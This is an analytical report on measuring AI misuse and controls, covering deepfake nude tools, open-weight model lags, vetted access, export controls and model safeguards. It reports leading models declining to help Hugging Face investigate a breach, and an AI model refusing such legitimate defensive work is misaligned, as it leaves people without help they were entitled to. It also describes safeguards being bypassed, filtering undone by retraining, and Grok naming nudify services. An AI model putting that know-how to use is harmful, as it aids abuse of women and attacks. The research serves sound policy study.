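Researchers have measured fake sexual images better than any other diffuse misuse of AI, mainly because many people request and share them on public websites. Since early 2025, a leading site for sharing them has closed, a leading model-sharing site has banned models of real people, and several governments have passed new laws. None of these changes has clearly reduced the total number of images. The steepest recorded fall came when X put new limits on a single hosted service, the chatbot Grok, and part of that fall might have happened anyway.

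### Hosted tools and downloaded models

A hosted nudify tool turns an uploaded photo into a fake nude entirely on its operator's computers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites offering such tools in March 2026. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, though someone who visited three sites was probably counted three times. Some sites charged as little as $1 an image.

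The alternative is to download an open-weight image model and adapt it to one person. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the model unchanged and trains a small add-on that reproduces a particular face or body. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that this can take as few as 20 photos, 15 minutes and a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. People can also download a finished add-on from a model-sharing site.

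Hosted tools depend on many ordinary companies. Roughly three-quarters of the 181 websites use Cloudflare or Vercel to deliver their pages. Many sites also share an owner, who can keep spare addresses in case one disappears. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 busy sites and found at least 12 groups that each seemed to have a common operator. Some sites show a familiar card payment page but convert the money to cryptocurrency out of view, so the card company may not know what it is helping to sell.

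None of these companies can cut off someone who has already downloaded a model.

### After MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes, for years one of the largest sites for fake sexual images and videos, opened about a week after Reddit closed a forum for face-swapped celebrity pornography in February 2018. The forum had more than 90,000 subscribers, and many of them moved to MrDeepfakes, according to Ding and colleagues, among others.

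On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had already promised to sign. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. Nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the shutdown. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as one shock and measured what happened next on the message board 4chan and two large pornography forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them.

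The researchers used the synthetic control method, combining sections of a website instead of regions. Each site has one or more sections with many fake sexual images, and others for ordinary pornography (about a dozen on 4chan and dozens on each of the two forums). For each section with fakes, the researchers built a mixture of ordinary sections that had followed the same path since November 2024. They compared the two for 23 weeks, until the end of September 2025. An event that affects a whole site, such as a surge of visitors, should change both sides of the comparison equally.

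They counted new posts on all three sites and, on the two forums, newly active contributors, meaning people posting for the first time in at least two months. To judge whether chance could explain a change, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the events had targeted it, and ranked the sections by how sharply each departed from its earlier pattern.

| Section | What they counted | Average weekly difference from the mixture | Rank of the change |
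|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

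As a share of each section's average for the whole period, posts rose by about a third on 4chan, half on Website A and a tenth in Website B's AI section. The 4chan result is the least certain statistically, because any one of ten sections has a one in ten chance of ranking first by chance alone.

The sites also have different victims. Website A accepts only fakes of adults with some public profile. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan and found that 86% asked for a fake sexual image, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

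These results make it unlikely that the vote and the closure frightened off many people on the three sites. They are weaker evidence that the events increased the sharing of fakes, because the rise on Website A began in mid-March, before either event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have been anticipating the law, or reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required websites to assess the risk of illegal content by 16 March. When they moved the starting date back to that deadline, the estimate hardly changed, at 763 extra posts a week. But the rise may also have had nothing to do with any of these events.

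Better image software could also explain the rise. A new AI tool would increase posts in the AI sections and leave ordinary pornography unchanged, and the method would count the difference as an effect of the vote and the closure. The size of the rise makes this explanation more plausible. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many a week. Unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier by the end, its former users can explain only a small part of the increase.

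Smaller problems affect the other two sites. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its comparison starts just as its users were returning. On Website B, users choose their own labels, and some may have switched from "celebrities" to "AI-generated" without posting anything new.

The study also can't show whether the total rose or fell, because it doesn't count what disappeared with MrDeepfakes or what people share in private messages. It can't separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure either. It provides little evidence about the law's main protection for victims, because platforms didn't have to remove reported images within 48 hours until May 2026, eight months after the study ended.

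### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues counted models on Civitai tagged "celebrity", which almost always meant that a model could produce realistic pictures of a particular person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each. Of the 2,083 models of real people that the researchers checked by hand on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Not all of the women were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

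Not every such model is for making sexual images. Only 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such tags out. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of images made, since someone who downloads a model may never use it or may make thousands of pictures with it.

After Civitai's ban in April 2025, users moved more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, about 15% of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The ban may have removed less of the supply than that percentage suggests, because the 5,000 are only the models that someone found on one other site. Users may well have saved the most popular models first, and every earlier download still works.

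A few months before the move, Hawkins and colleagues had searched Hugging Face's more popular image models and found fewer than 200 that depicted real people. Their search left out rarely used models, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large.

Nobody seems to have measured whether Civitai's ban reduced the number of fake images. It probably mostly hindered casual users who wanted a ready-made model of someone famous. It would have made little difference to a pupil who wanted a fake nude of a classmate, because nobody had uploaded a model of her and a nudify site needs only one photo.

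A stronger version of the same policy would target uploaders. All the celebrity models on Civitai came from only 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975. Closing the most active accounts could slow the uploading of new models, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest, but a banned user can open another account or upload elsewhere.

### App stores and advertisements

Apple and Google have removed nudify apps from their stores several times. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American research group, reported more than 100 such apps, and each company took down more than two dozen. For its follow-up, *Dangerous by Design*, the group searched both stores for seven terms, such as "undress" and "face swap", and tested the first ten results for each. It found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could undress a woman in a photo or show her scantily clad. Apple then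 removed another 15 apps and Google another seven.

The later removals may have worked better. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, but in June the same search terms returned none. Those searches can't detect general photo editors and face-swap apps that can make such images but don't advertise it, and people recommend these apps to one another online.

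Some developers kept their apps in the store by changing them. In January, DreamFace would make a clothed woman topless. When the Tech Transparency Project tested it again, it would only put her in a bikini. This was a partial improvement, and people could keep using the app for other purposes. The apps in the follow-up had been downloaded 483 million times, but that total is a poor measure of how many people wanted sexual images, because many of them probably only wanted to edit a photo or swap faces with a friend.

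Advertising has been harder to stop. Indicator (2025) found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram that year, at least 9,156 of them after 10 September, even though Meta, which owns both platforms, prohibits such advertisements. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's study for the research company Graphika, describes how advertisers adapted by dropping words like "undress", covering parts of the pictures with black boxes, and linking to websites that looked harmless to automated checks but sent human visitors to the nudify service. On X, a network of about 45,000 accounts, most of them probably automated, posted more than 74,000 times for a single service in 11 months. Other promoters planted documents with links on the websites of universities and American state agencies, because search engines treat those sites as reliable.

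### Visits to nudify sites

Ten leading nudify sites that Indicator tracks received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. During those six months, MrDeepfakes closed and the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. Visits to ClothOff, the site in the New Jersey lawsuit, rose to 1.98 million, more than double their earlier monthly average. If ClothOff is one of the ten, the other nine together probably received fewer visits than before, so traffic may have shifted between sites even though the total changed little.

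This is only a before-and-after comparison, and visits might have grown much faster without the closure of MrDeepfakes and the new Act. But neither directly restricted nudify tools, so a large fall would have been surprising.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports 161 million visits to the top ten sites on its list between December 2025 and February 2026, or about 54 million a month. That is about five times Indicator's figure from a few months earlier, but the two lists cover different sites, so the gap doesn't measure growth in traffic. The institute also included face-swap sites and general image editors that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors must have had innocent purposes.

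The institute's figures are more useful for showing how people reach these sites.

| How visitors arrived | Visits, December 2025 to February 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the address or using a bookmark | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

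YouTube sent 1.82 million of the visitors from social media and X sent 1.3 million. If social networks had blocked every link, the ten sites would have lost at most 3.6% of their visits straight away. The long-term loss could be larger, because people who now type in the address must have heard of the site somewhere. Search engines could have a bigger immediate effect, but they can't stop the half of visitors who go to the sites directly.

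### Why visits are a poor guide to the number of victims

All these traffic figures are estimates that the analytics company Similarweb or comparable services modeled from partial data. Even an exact count of visits would be a misleading measure of how many fake images people make. Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors, of whom 900 only look around and 100 make three images each. If a new fee drives away the 900, visits fall by 90%, but the number of fake images stays at 300.

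Those 300 images might show 300 different women or the same woman 300 times. Visit counts also don't measure how far each picture spreads, which can range from nobody but its maker to a pupil's whole school. They leave out people who use a downloaded model or a bot on the messaging service Telegram, so if enforcement pushes users to these tools, visits fall while the harm continues.

Surveys of possible victims avoid some of these problems, although people can't report a fake they don't know about. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. The questions were too different to compare the two countries. Asking the same question every year would at least show whether the problem was growing.

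### What happened when X restricted Grok

X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing people on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for public posts in which users asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. It found more than 428,000 between the start of November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them in roughly the two weeks before 11 January. About 33,000 were from February and 15,000 from March. The weekly rate in March was more than 95% below the peak.

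The number of new images probably fell even further, because Grok seems to have stopped fulfilling the requests in these posts. This is the largest measured drop in any part of the market. X could achieve it because Grok is a hosted service.

But the new limits may not explain the whole drop. The peak coincided with the heaviest news coverage and had passed before X added the stronger safeguards. Social media trends often fade on their own, and there was no similar chatbot without limits for comparison. The count also excludes private requests in Grok's own app or on its website. When the Tech Transparency Project later tested the mobile app, the app blocked requests to undress women.

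The same safeguards didn't protect every product that used Grok's technology. The project also tested Uncensored AI, an independent app that sent users' photos to xAI, the company behind Grok. The app produced a topless picture of a woman from an ordinary photo. Its developer said he hadn't known this was possible and tightened the settings. A company that sells access to its model therefore has to apply safeguards to its business customers too.

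Some people who could no longer use Grok may have switched to nudify services. Patane found users on X asking Grok which app had produced an undressed picture, and Grok replying with the names of nudify services and links to them. Monthly traffic to those services before and after 14 January could show how common this switching was, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue published only one total for the three months.

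### Laws on publishing and laws on tools

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a use control. It criminalizes publishing real or fake intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them, but it requires nothing of the company that made the tool. Indicator warned before the law passed that it would lead to cases against teenagers but not against the adults who profit from nudify apps. European and British lawmakers have since targeted the tools as well.

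| Law | What it covers | Type of control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing intimate images without consent; removal within 48 hours of a report | Use control | Criminal ban since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Use control | Offences since 6 February 2026 |
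| UK Crime and Policing Act | Supplying nudify tools; removal within 48 hours of a report | Supply control; use control | Became law on 29 April 2026 |
| Minnesota's nudification law | Offering nudify technology | Supply control | xAI sued to block it in July 2026 |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Selling nudify tools, selling general tools without adequate safeguards, and using either to make such images | Supply control; product design mandate; use control | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

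It is too early to judge the EU ban. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The guidelines matter most for general image generators, whose makers need to know which safeguards are adequate. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) mentions safe prompt design and systems that detect abuse as safeguards.

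Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky. This is a serious threat to a large company with offices in Europe, but much less of one to an anonymous operator. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could identify only 14 companies behind the 181 sites, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. One busy site was registered in both England and Belize and claimed to operate under Estonian law. The ban will therefore probably change mainstream image generators first, and dedicated nudify sites only if hosts, search engines and payment companies also act against them.

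Britain will offer an earlier test. On 1 April 2026, four weeks before the Crime and Policing Act became law, 163 of the 181 sites were accessible there. Only two checked users' ages, although pornographic sites had been required to do so since July 2025. Repeating that count would show whether operators are leaving the British market, but not whether their customers are still reaching the sites through VPNs.

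A law against nudify tools can also cover too much. Techdirt agreed that the apps are harmful but called Minnesota's law badly drafted and argued that it violates the First Amendment. If xAI wins its lawsuit, other states may have to write narrower laws. Civil liberties groups similarly fear that people will use the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal procedure against lawful material they dislike, since a platform with 48 hours to decide has good reason to delete material before investigating.

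There has been little public enforcement against websites so far. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined 4chan, which disputes that British law applies to it. In March 2026, Ofcom also opened an investigation into two image-sharing boards. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to a dozen websites in May 2026 to remind them of the removal duty.

Police have also arrested several people for making sexual images of children with Grok, in some cases because X had reported them, according to Techdirt. Such arrests are harder when someone runs a downloaded model at home, because no company has a record of their requests. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 4chan users who dismissed the idea that nudification could be illegal, including one who compared it to editing a photo in Photoshop. Research on drink-driving suggests that a few visible prosecutions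 would do more to change their minds than longer sentences.

### Removing images and helping victims

The best evidence on removal comes from an experiment on X before the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Qiwei Li and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images and reported half as nonconsensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others in three weeks. Indicator cites the result as a sign of how much a legal duty to remove images can achieve, because American copyright law already gave platforms a strong reason to act on copyright reports.

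The experiment was small and covered only one platform, but its design was strong because the two groups of images differed mainly in the type of complaint. Repeating it now would show whether the new law has closed the gap. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can complain if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline, but gives no figures on how often platforms miss it.

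Removing an image within 48 hours can also be too slow. If 1,000 people would eventually see it, 800 of them on the first day, removal after 48 hours stops fewer than 200 people from seeing it. On 4chan, posts disappear automatically within days, often before anyone could act on a complaint, but users may already have saved the pictures. Website A seems to ignore all removal requests. In late March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found sexualised images on X that Grok had made in December.

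Many fakes never appear on a public page. Indicator notes that they are just as likely to spread through direct messages, disappearing posts or phones that people pass around. In those cases a victim has no page to report, and help has to come from parents, the school or the police.

There is hardly any evidence on which kinds of help work. Counts of removed images don't show whether a girl felt able to go back to school or whether her classmates stopped harassing her. Researchers could find out by following victims for a year or two after they first report an image, and comparing schools that respond in different ways. They could also randomly assign schools to different kinds of teacher training, since teachers have to respond to these cases whatever tool the pupils used.

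## How long limits on capable models last

Limits on nudify tools can no longer keep the ability to make fake nudes scarce, because people have already downloaded image models that can make them. Developers and governments have a better chance with general-purpose models whose abilities are new. Nobody has run a controlled study of such limits. The evidence consists of test scores, prices and a few episodes in which a company or government restricted access, and almost none of it measures misuse.

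### How far behind open-weight models are

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, the limit lasts until somebody else publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Researchers estimate this lag by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights were released on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, and a company may have had the same ability in private for longer.

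The research group Epoch AI measures hacking ability separately. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

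The age of the models explains a little of the difference between three months and six or seven. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about seven weeks when Epoch published its figure, and Kimi's for four weeks when Raschka did. When the weights came out, the lag was roughly five months for GLM-5.3 and two months for Kimi.

The rest of the difference comes from the choice of models and tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't exist in October. Closed models had also just improved suddenly at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the gains of two closed models in April 2026 as some of the largest the institute has observed. An open-weight model that hasn't made similar gains falls behind on hacking even if it keeps up in other subjects.

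But the lag isn't always longer for hacking. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On hacking, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, but overall it matched only a closed model from the previous December.

AISI found two different lags for GLM-5.2. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it has few such simulations. The simulations also have no defenders trying to stop the attack, so neither result translates directly into successful crimes.

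The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
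| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months in October 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 in simulated attacks |
| CAISI | Hacking; general | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months; about 6 months |

These figures show no steady trend. AISI measured a hacking lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its tests the lag has since shrunk. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the general lag rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to about four in May 2026.

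If the leading developers published their weights on the day they released a model, the lag would be zero. In that sense, the lag is the delay gained by keeping weights private. People who want to misuse the closed model can still use it during those months, but only through its developer's service. The lag doesn't measure how many people would have misused the weights, or how much of the delay comes from other obstacles, such as a shortage of chips.

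### The falling price of an ability

An AI ability can be publicly available and still cost too much for most people who would misuse it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. Early in 2025, answering 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

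Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If hacking gets cheaper as quickly as the skills in the five tests, such an attack will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years.

Prices may not keep falling at the same rate. They drop 75-fold a year when an ability is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, so the $1,000 task could cost anywhere from $13 to $213 after one year, depending on how new the ability is. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower overall rate of five- to tenfold a year, which would still bring the task within a teenager's budget, at $10 to $40 after two years.

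Many of the cheapest models are hosted services with safeguards, so falling prices don't automatically help misusers, but open-weight models are getting cheap too. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared. It cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year or less before. A misuser who runs a model at home doesn't need a computing company that could notice the misuse and cut them off.

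### Vetted access to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Its Project Glasswing programme let selected organisations use the model to find flaws in important software. This is vetted access, a supply control in which the developer decides who is trustworthy before they use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI also requires organisations to register for its models that are most capable of exploiting flaws.

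Anthropic's researchers think the head start lasted about five months. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that malicious actors now had access to similar abilities. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if governments distrust open ones, so it has a reason to stress how capable GLM-5.3 is. Epoch's index puts GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165, which suggests that the two models were not quite equal.

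Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* in June, soon after GLM-5.2 came out, that the restriction had already lost its purpose. CAISI's tests suggest this was premature, because GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

Limiting Mythos to vetted users may also have kept less capability from everyone else than it seemed to. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such a model, often more cheaply. The security company Aisle claimed that its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests. Skilled attackers might have managed without Mythos, so the restriction probably mattered most for less skilled people.

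The record of attacks is not enough to tell whether the delay prevented harm. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, links to data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. In late October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described a wave of newly disclosed critical flaws as the point when AI's cybersecurity risks began to materialise. The wave came about two months after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which is consistent with restriction having prevented some harm until then. But disclosed flaws are those that somebody found and reported, and defenders with access to closed models were also searching for them.

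### Eighteen days of export controls

From 12 to 30 June 2026, the American government applied export controls to two related Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Export controls limit what a company may supply to foreign customers. They apply by country or nationality, regardless of how people use the product, so an honest foreign company loses access along with a foreign criminal.

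Axios reported that the administration was still debating how to release the two models while the controls were in force. The controls, which ended after 18 days, therefore look more like a pause while officials settled the terms than a lasting ban. Fable's successors later went on sale to the public.

This is the only recent case in which a government abruptly restricted leading general-purpose models by name, but it is hard to use as a natural experiment. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the controls began, which is too short to establish a normal level of misuse for an interrupted time series. The period afterwards is just as hard to interpret, because new models gain users quickly whether or not a government has just restricted them.

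Eighteen days is also very short. Researchers could detect the six-week fall in attacks after the 2022 booter seizures only because they had counts going back months. Nobody has published a comparable count of crimes committed with Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

Substitutes were available the whole time. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the first week of the controls, and anyone could download it. OpenAI made its hacking model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive that month, and Axios noted that it beat Mythos 5 on important tests. If misuse had stayed the same, that could have meant either that the controls failed or that misusers had never relied on the two models. A drop in misuse would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary weekly variation.

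### Chips and remote computing

Chips can't be copied freely, which removes one way of evading controls on them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, built with Chinese chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. China evidently hasn't found a full substitute for American chips.

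Controls on chip exports do leak. Trade data Stewart describes suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, nearly 20 times the value of the network Gomes cites. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

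The rule is too new to have measurable effects. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cited unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects that losing all access to overseas computing could double the time between its major releases to a year or more. This is a forecast, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has reason to emphasise the damage.

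These estimates assume that the forecast is right, that Moonshot is the only company publishing leading open-weight models, and that each new model starts 64 days behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from 64 to about 247 days before the next model reset it, and would average five months. With a release every year, it would grow to about 429 days and average eight months. Losing the chips would therefore add about three months to the average lag.

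Models published by companies outside China limit what controls on China can achieve. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Even if no Chinese developer had ever published a model, a misuser could have downloaded Ergo that day. So the controls could have lengthened the lag on that date from about three months to about six at most, assuming Amazon would have released Ergo anyway. They could have added more before Ergo came out on 1 December, so their value depends partly on how often American companies publish models.

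The lags also show that computing power and ability are only loosely connected. Chinese developers are about three months behind on general ability, although their country has received roughly a seventh as much computing power as the United States. This is partly because they rent chips abroad and learn from American models.

### Stopping distillation

A closed model's developer can look for customers who seem to be distilling it (training another model on its answers) and close their accounts. This control on the supply of outputs resembles drug enforcement at first, since the copier has to open new accounts and pay for more queries. But once the answers are saved, they are files that anyone can copy.

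Outsiders find it hard to tell whether one model was distilled from another, partly because models can also resemble each other when their developers trained them on the same public text. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of two American models. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, didn't respond to a request for comment.

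There is also disagreement about how much ability distillation passes on. An April 2026 White House memorandum stated that models distilled without permission don't match the original's full performance, although they can appear to on selected tests. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example.

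If the memorandum is right, open-weight models are further behind the frontier than the lags in the table show, and misusers are getting less capability than the scores suggest. If Lebovic is right, a distilled model that beats its source must have gained some of its ability from other training, and action against distillation wouldn't prevent that. Nobody has published an estimate of how much longer the lag would be without distillation, so Amodei's expectation that stricter rules would help remains untested.

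### Building limits into open-weight models

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to make the model stay safe afterwards. Refusals offer little protection once users can retrain the model, and some open-weight models rarely refuse even before retraining. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI.

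Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added more protection to GLM-5.3, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Fasano and colleagues still got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the test, but never succeeded with the same methods against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, so an independent replication would be useful. GLM-5.3's weaker result is unsurprising, because a screening system outside the model protects only people who keep it on.

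Limits last longer when developers filter the training data, because a model can't easily provide information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training several models from scratch. The filtering withstood considerable further training on the subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added later did, and it didn't measurably reduce the models' other abilities.

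The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it. They also had only 6.9 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 320 billion, and a larger model may be better at inferring the missing information. Filtering suits biology because much of the danger lies in specialised knowledge that most users never need. It suits hacking less well, because finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing it. Users can undo filtering meant to prevent fake nudes by retraining the model, as they did with the image model Wan.

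Other researchers have tried to train models so that later attempts to alter them either fail or ruin the model. Tamirisa and colleagues reported promising results in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Later that year, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the tests could make such defences look much weaker. A safeguard in a published model, unlike a safety cap, has to hold for years against anyone who tries to break it, and one person who succeeds can share the result with everyone.

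Developers can still make their models harder to alter, which may be enough to deter casual misusers. They can also delay publication. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months, but the delay inconvenienced honest users very little.

### What restriction costs honest users

Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same things, so a safeguard against hacking can block both. When the model-sharing company Hugging Face was investigating a breach of its systems in 2026, the leading American models declined to help because of their safeguards. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had the skill to switch models in an emergency, but a small hospital or town council might not.

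Vetted access can leave out smaller organizations, because a developer can check only so many applicants and tends to start with large, well-known ones. Z.ai argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools too. The company has a product to sell, but volunteers do maintain software that millions of people rely on, and attackers target small projects too. Faster vetting would let more of these teams and developers in without giving access to everyone.

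Broader restrictions would affect people whose work has nothing to do with computer security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A ban on open weights would affect both, but a limit on the most dangerous abilities hardly would, because neither needs a model that can break into a computer network. Mozilla campaigns for open software and chose its examples accordingly. It reports that the US government considered banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

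Private hosting is harder to preserve under a narrow limit. According to AISI, the benefits of open weights include that organisations can run a model without sending data to its developer, and that nobody can change or withdraw it later. A hospital with confidential records may want a highly capable open-weight model for those reasons, but the same features let a fraudster work unobserved.

Restriction can also push misusers towards tools that nobody monitors, as Gomes warns. Hugging Face made this kind of switch for a good purpose within a single investigation, and a criminal who knows about GLM-5.2 could do the same. The value of a restriction depends on what share of misusers switch. That share is unknown, because a company can count the accounts it closes but can't see whether their owners move to a model running on their own computers.

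## Defences against fraud and hacking that work whatever tool is used

Criminals can't get around a blocked payment or a repaired software flaw by switching to another AI model. But some find other ways to reach victims or collect the money, as figures from Britain and Singapore show.

### How AI enters fraud

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes how AI appears in complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Scammers use chatbots to write emails in the style of a chief executive requesting an urgent transfer. They also clone a relative's voice and call about a supposed emergency. Fake applicants for remote jobs disguise their voices in video interviews, usually to get into the employer's computer network. Investment fraudsters post fake celebrity endorsements and quickly generate thousands of conversations, each worded differently.

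| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and fake emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
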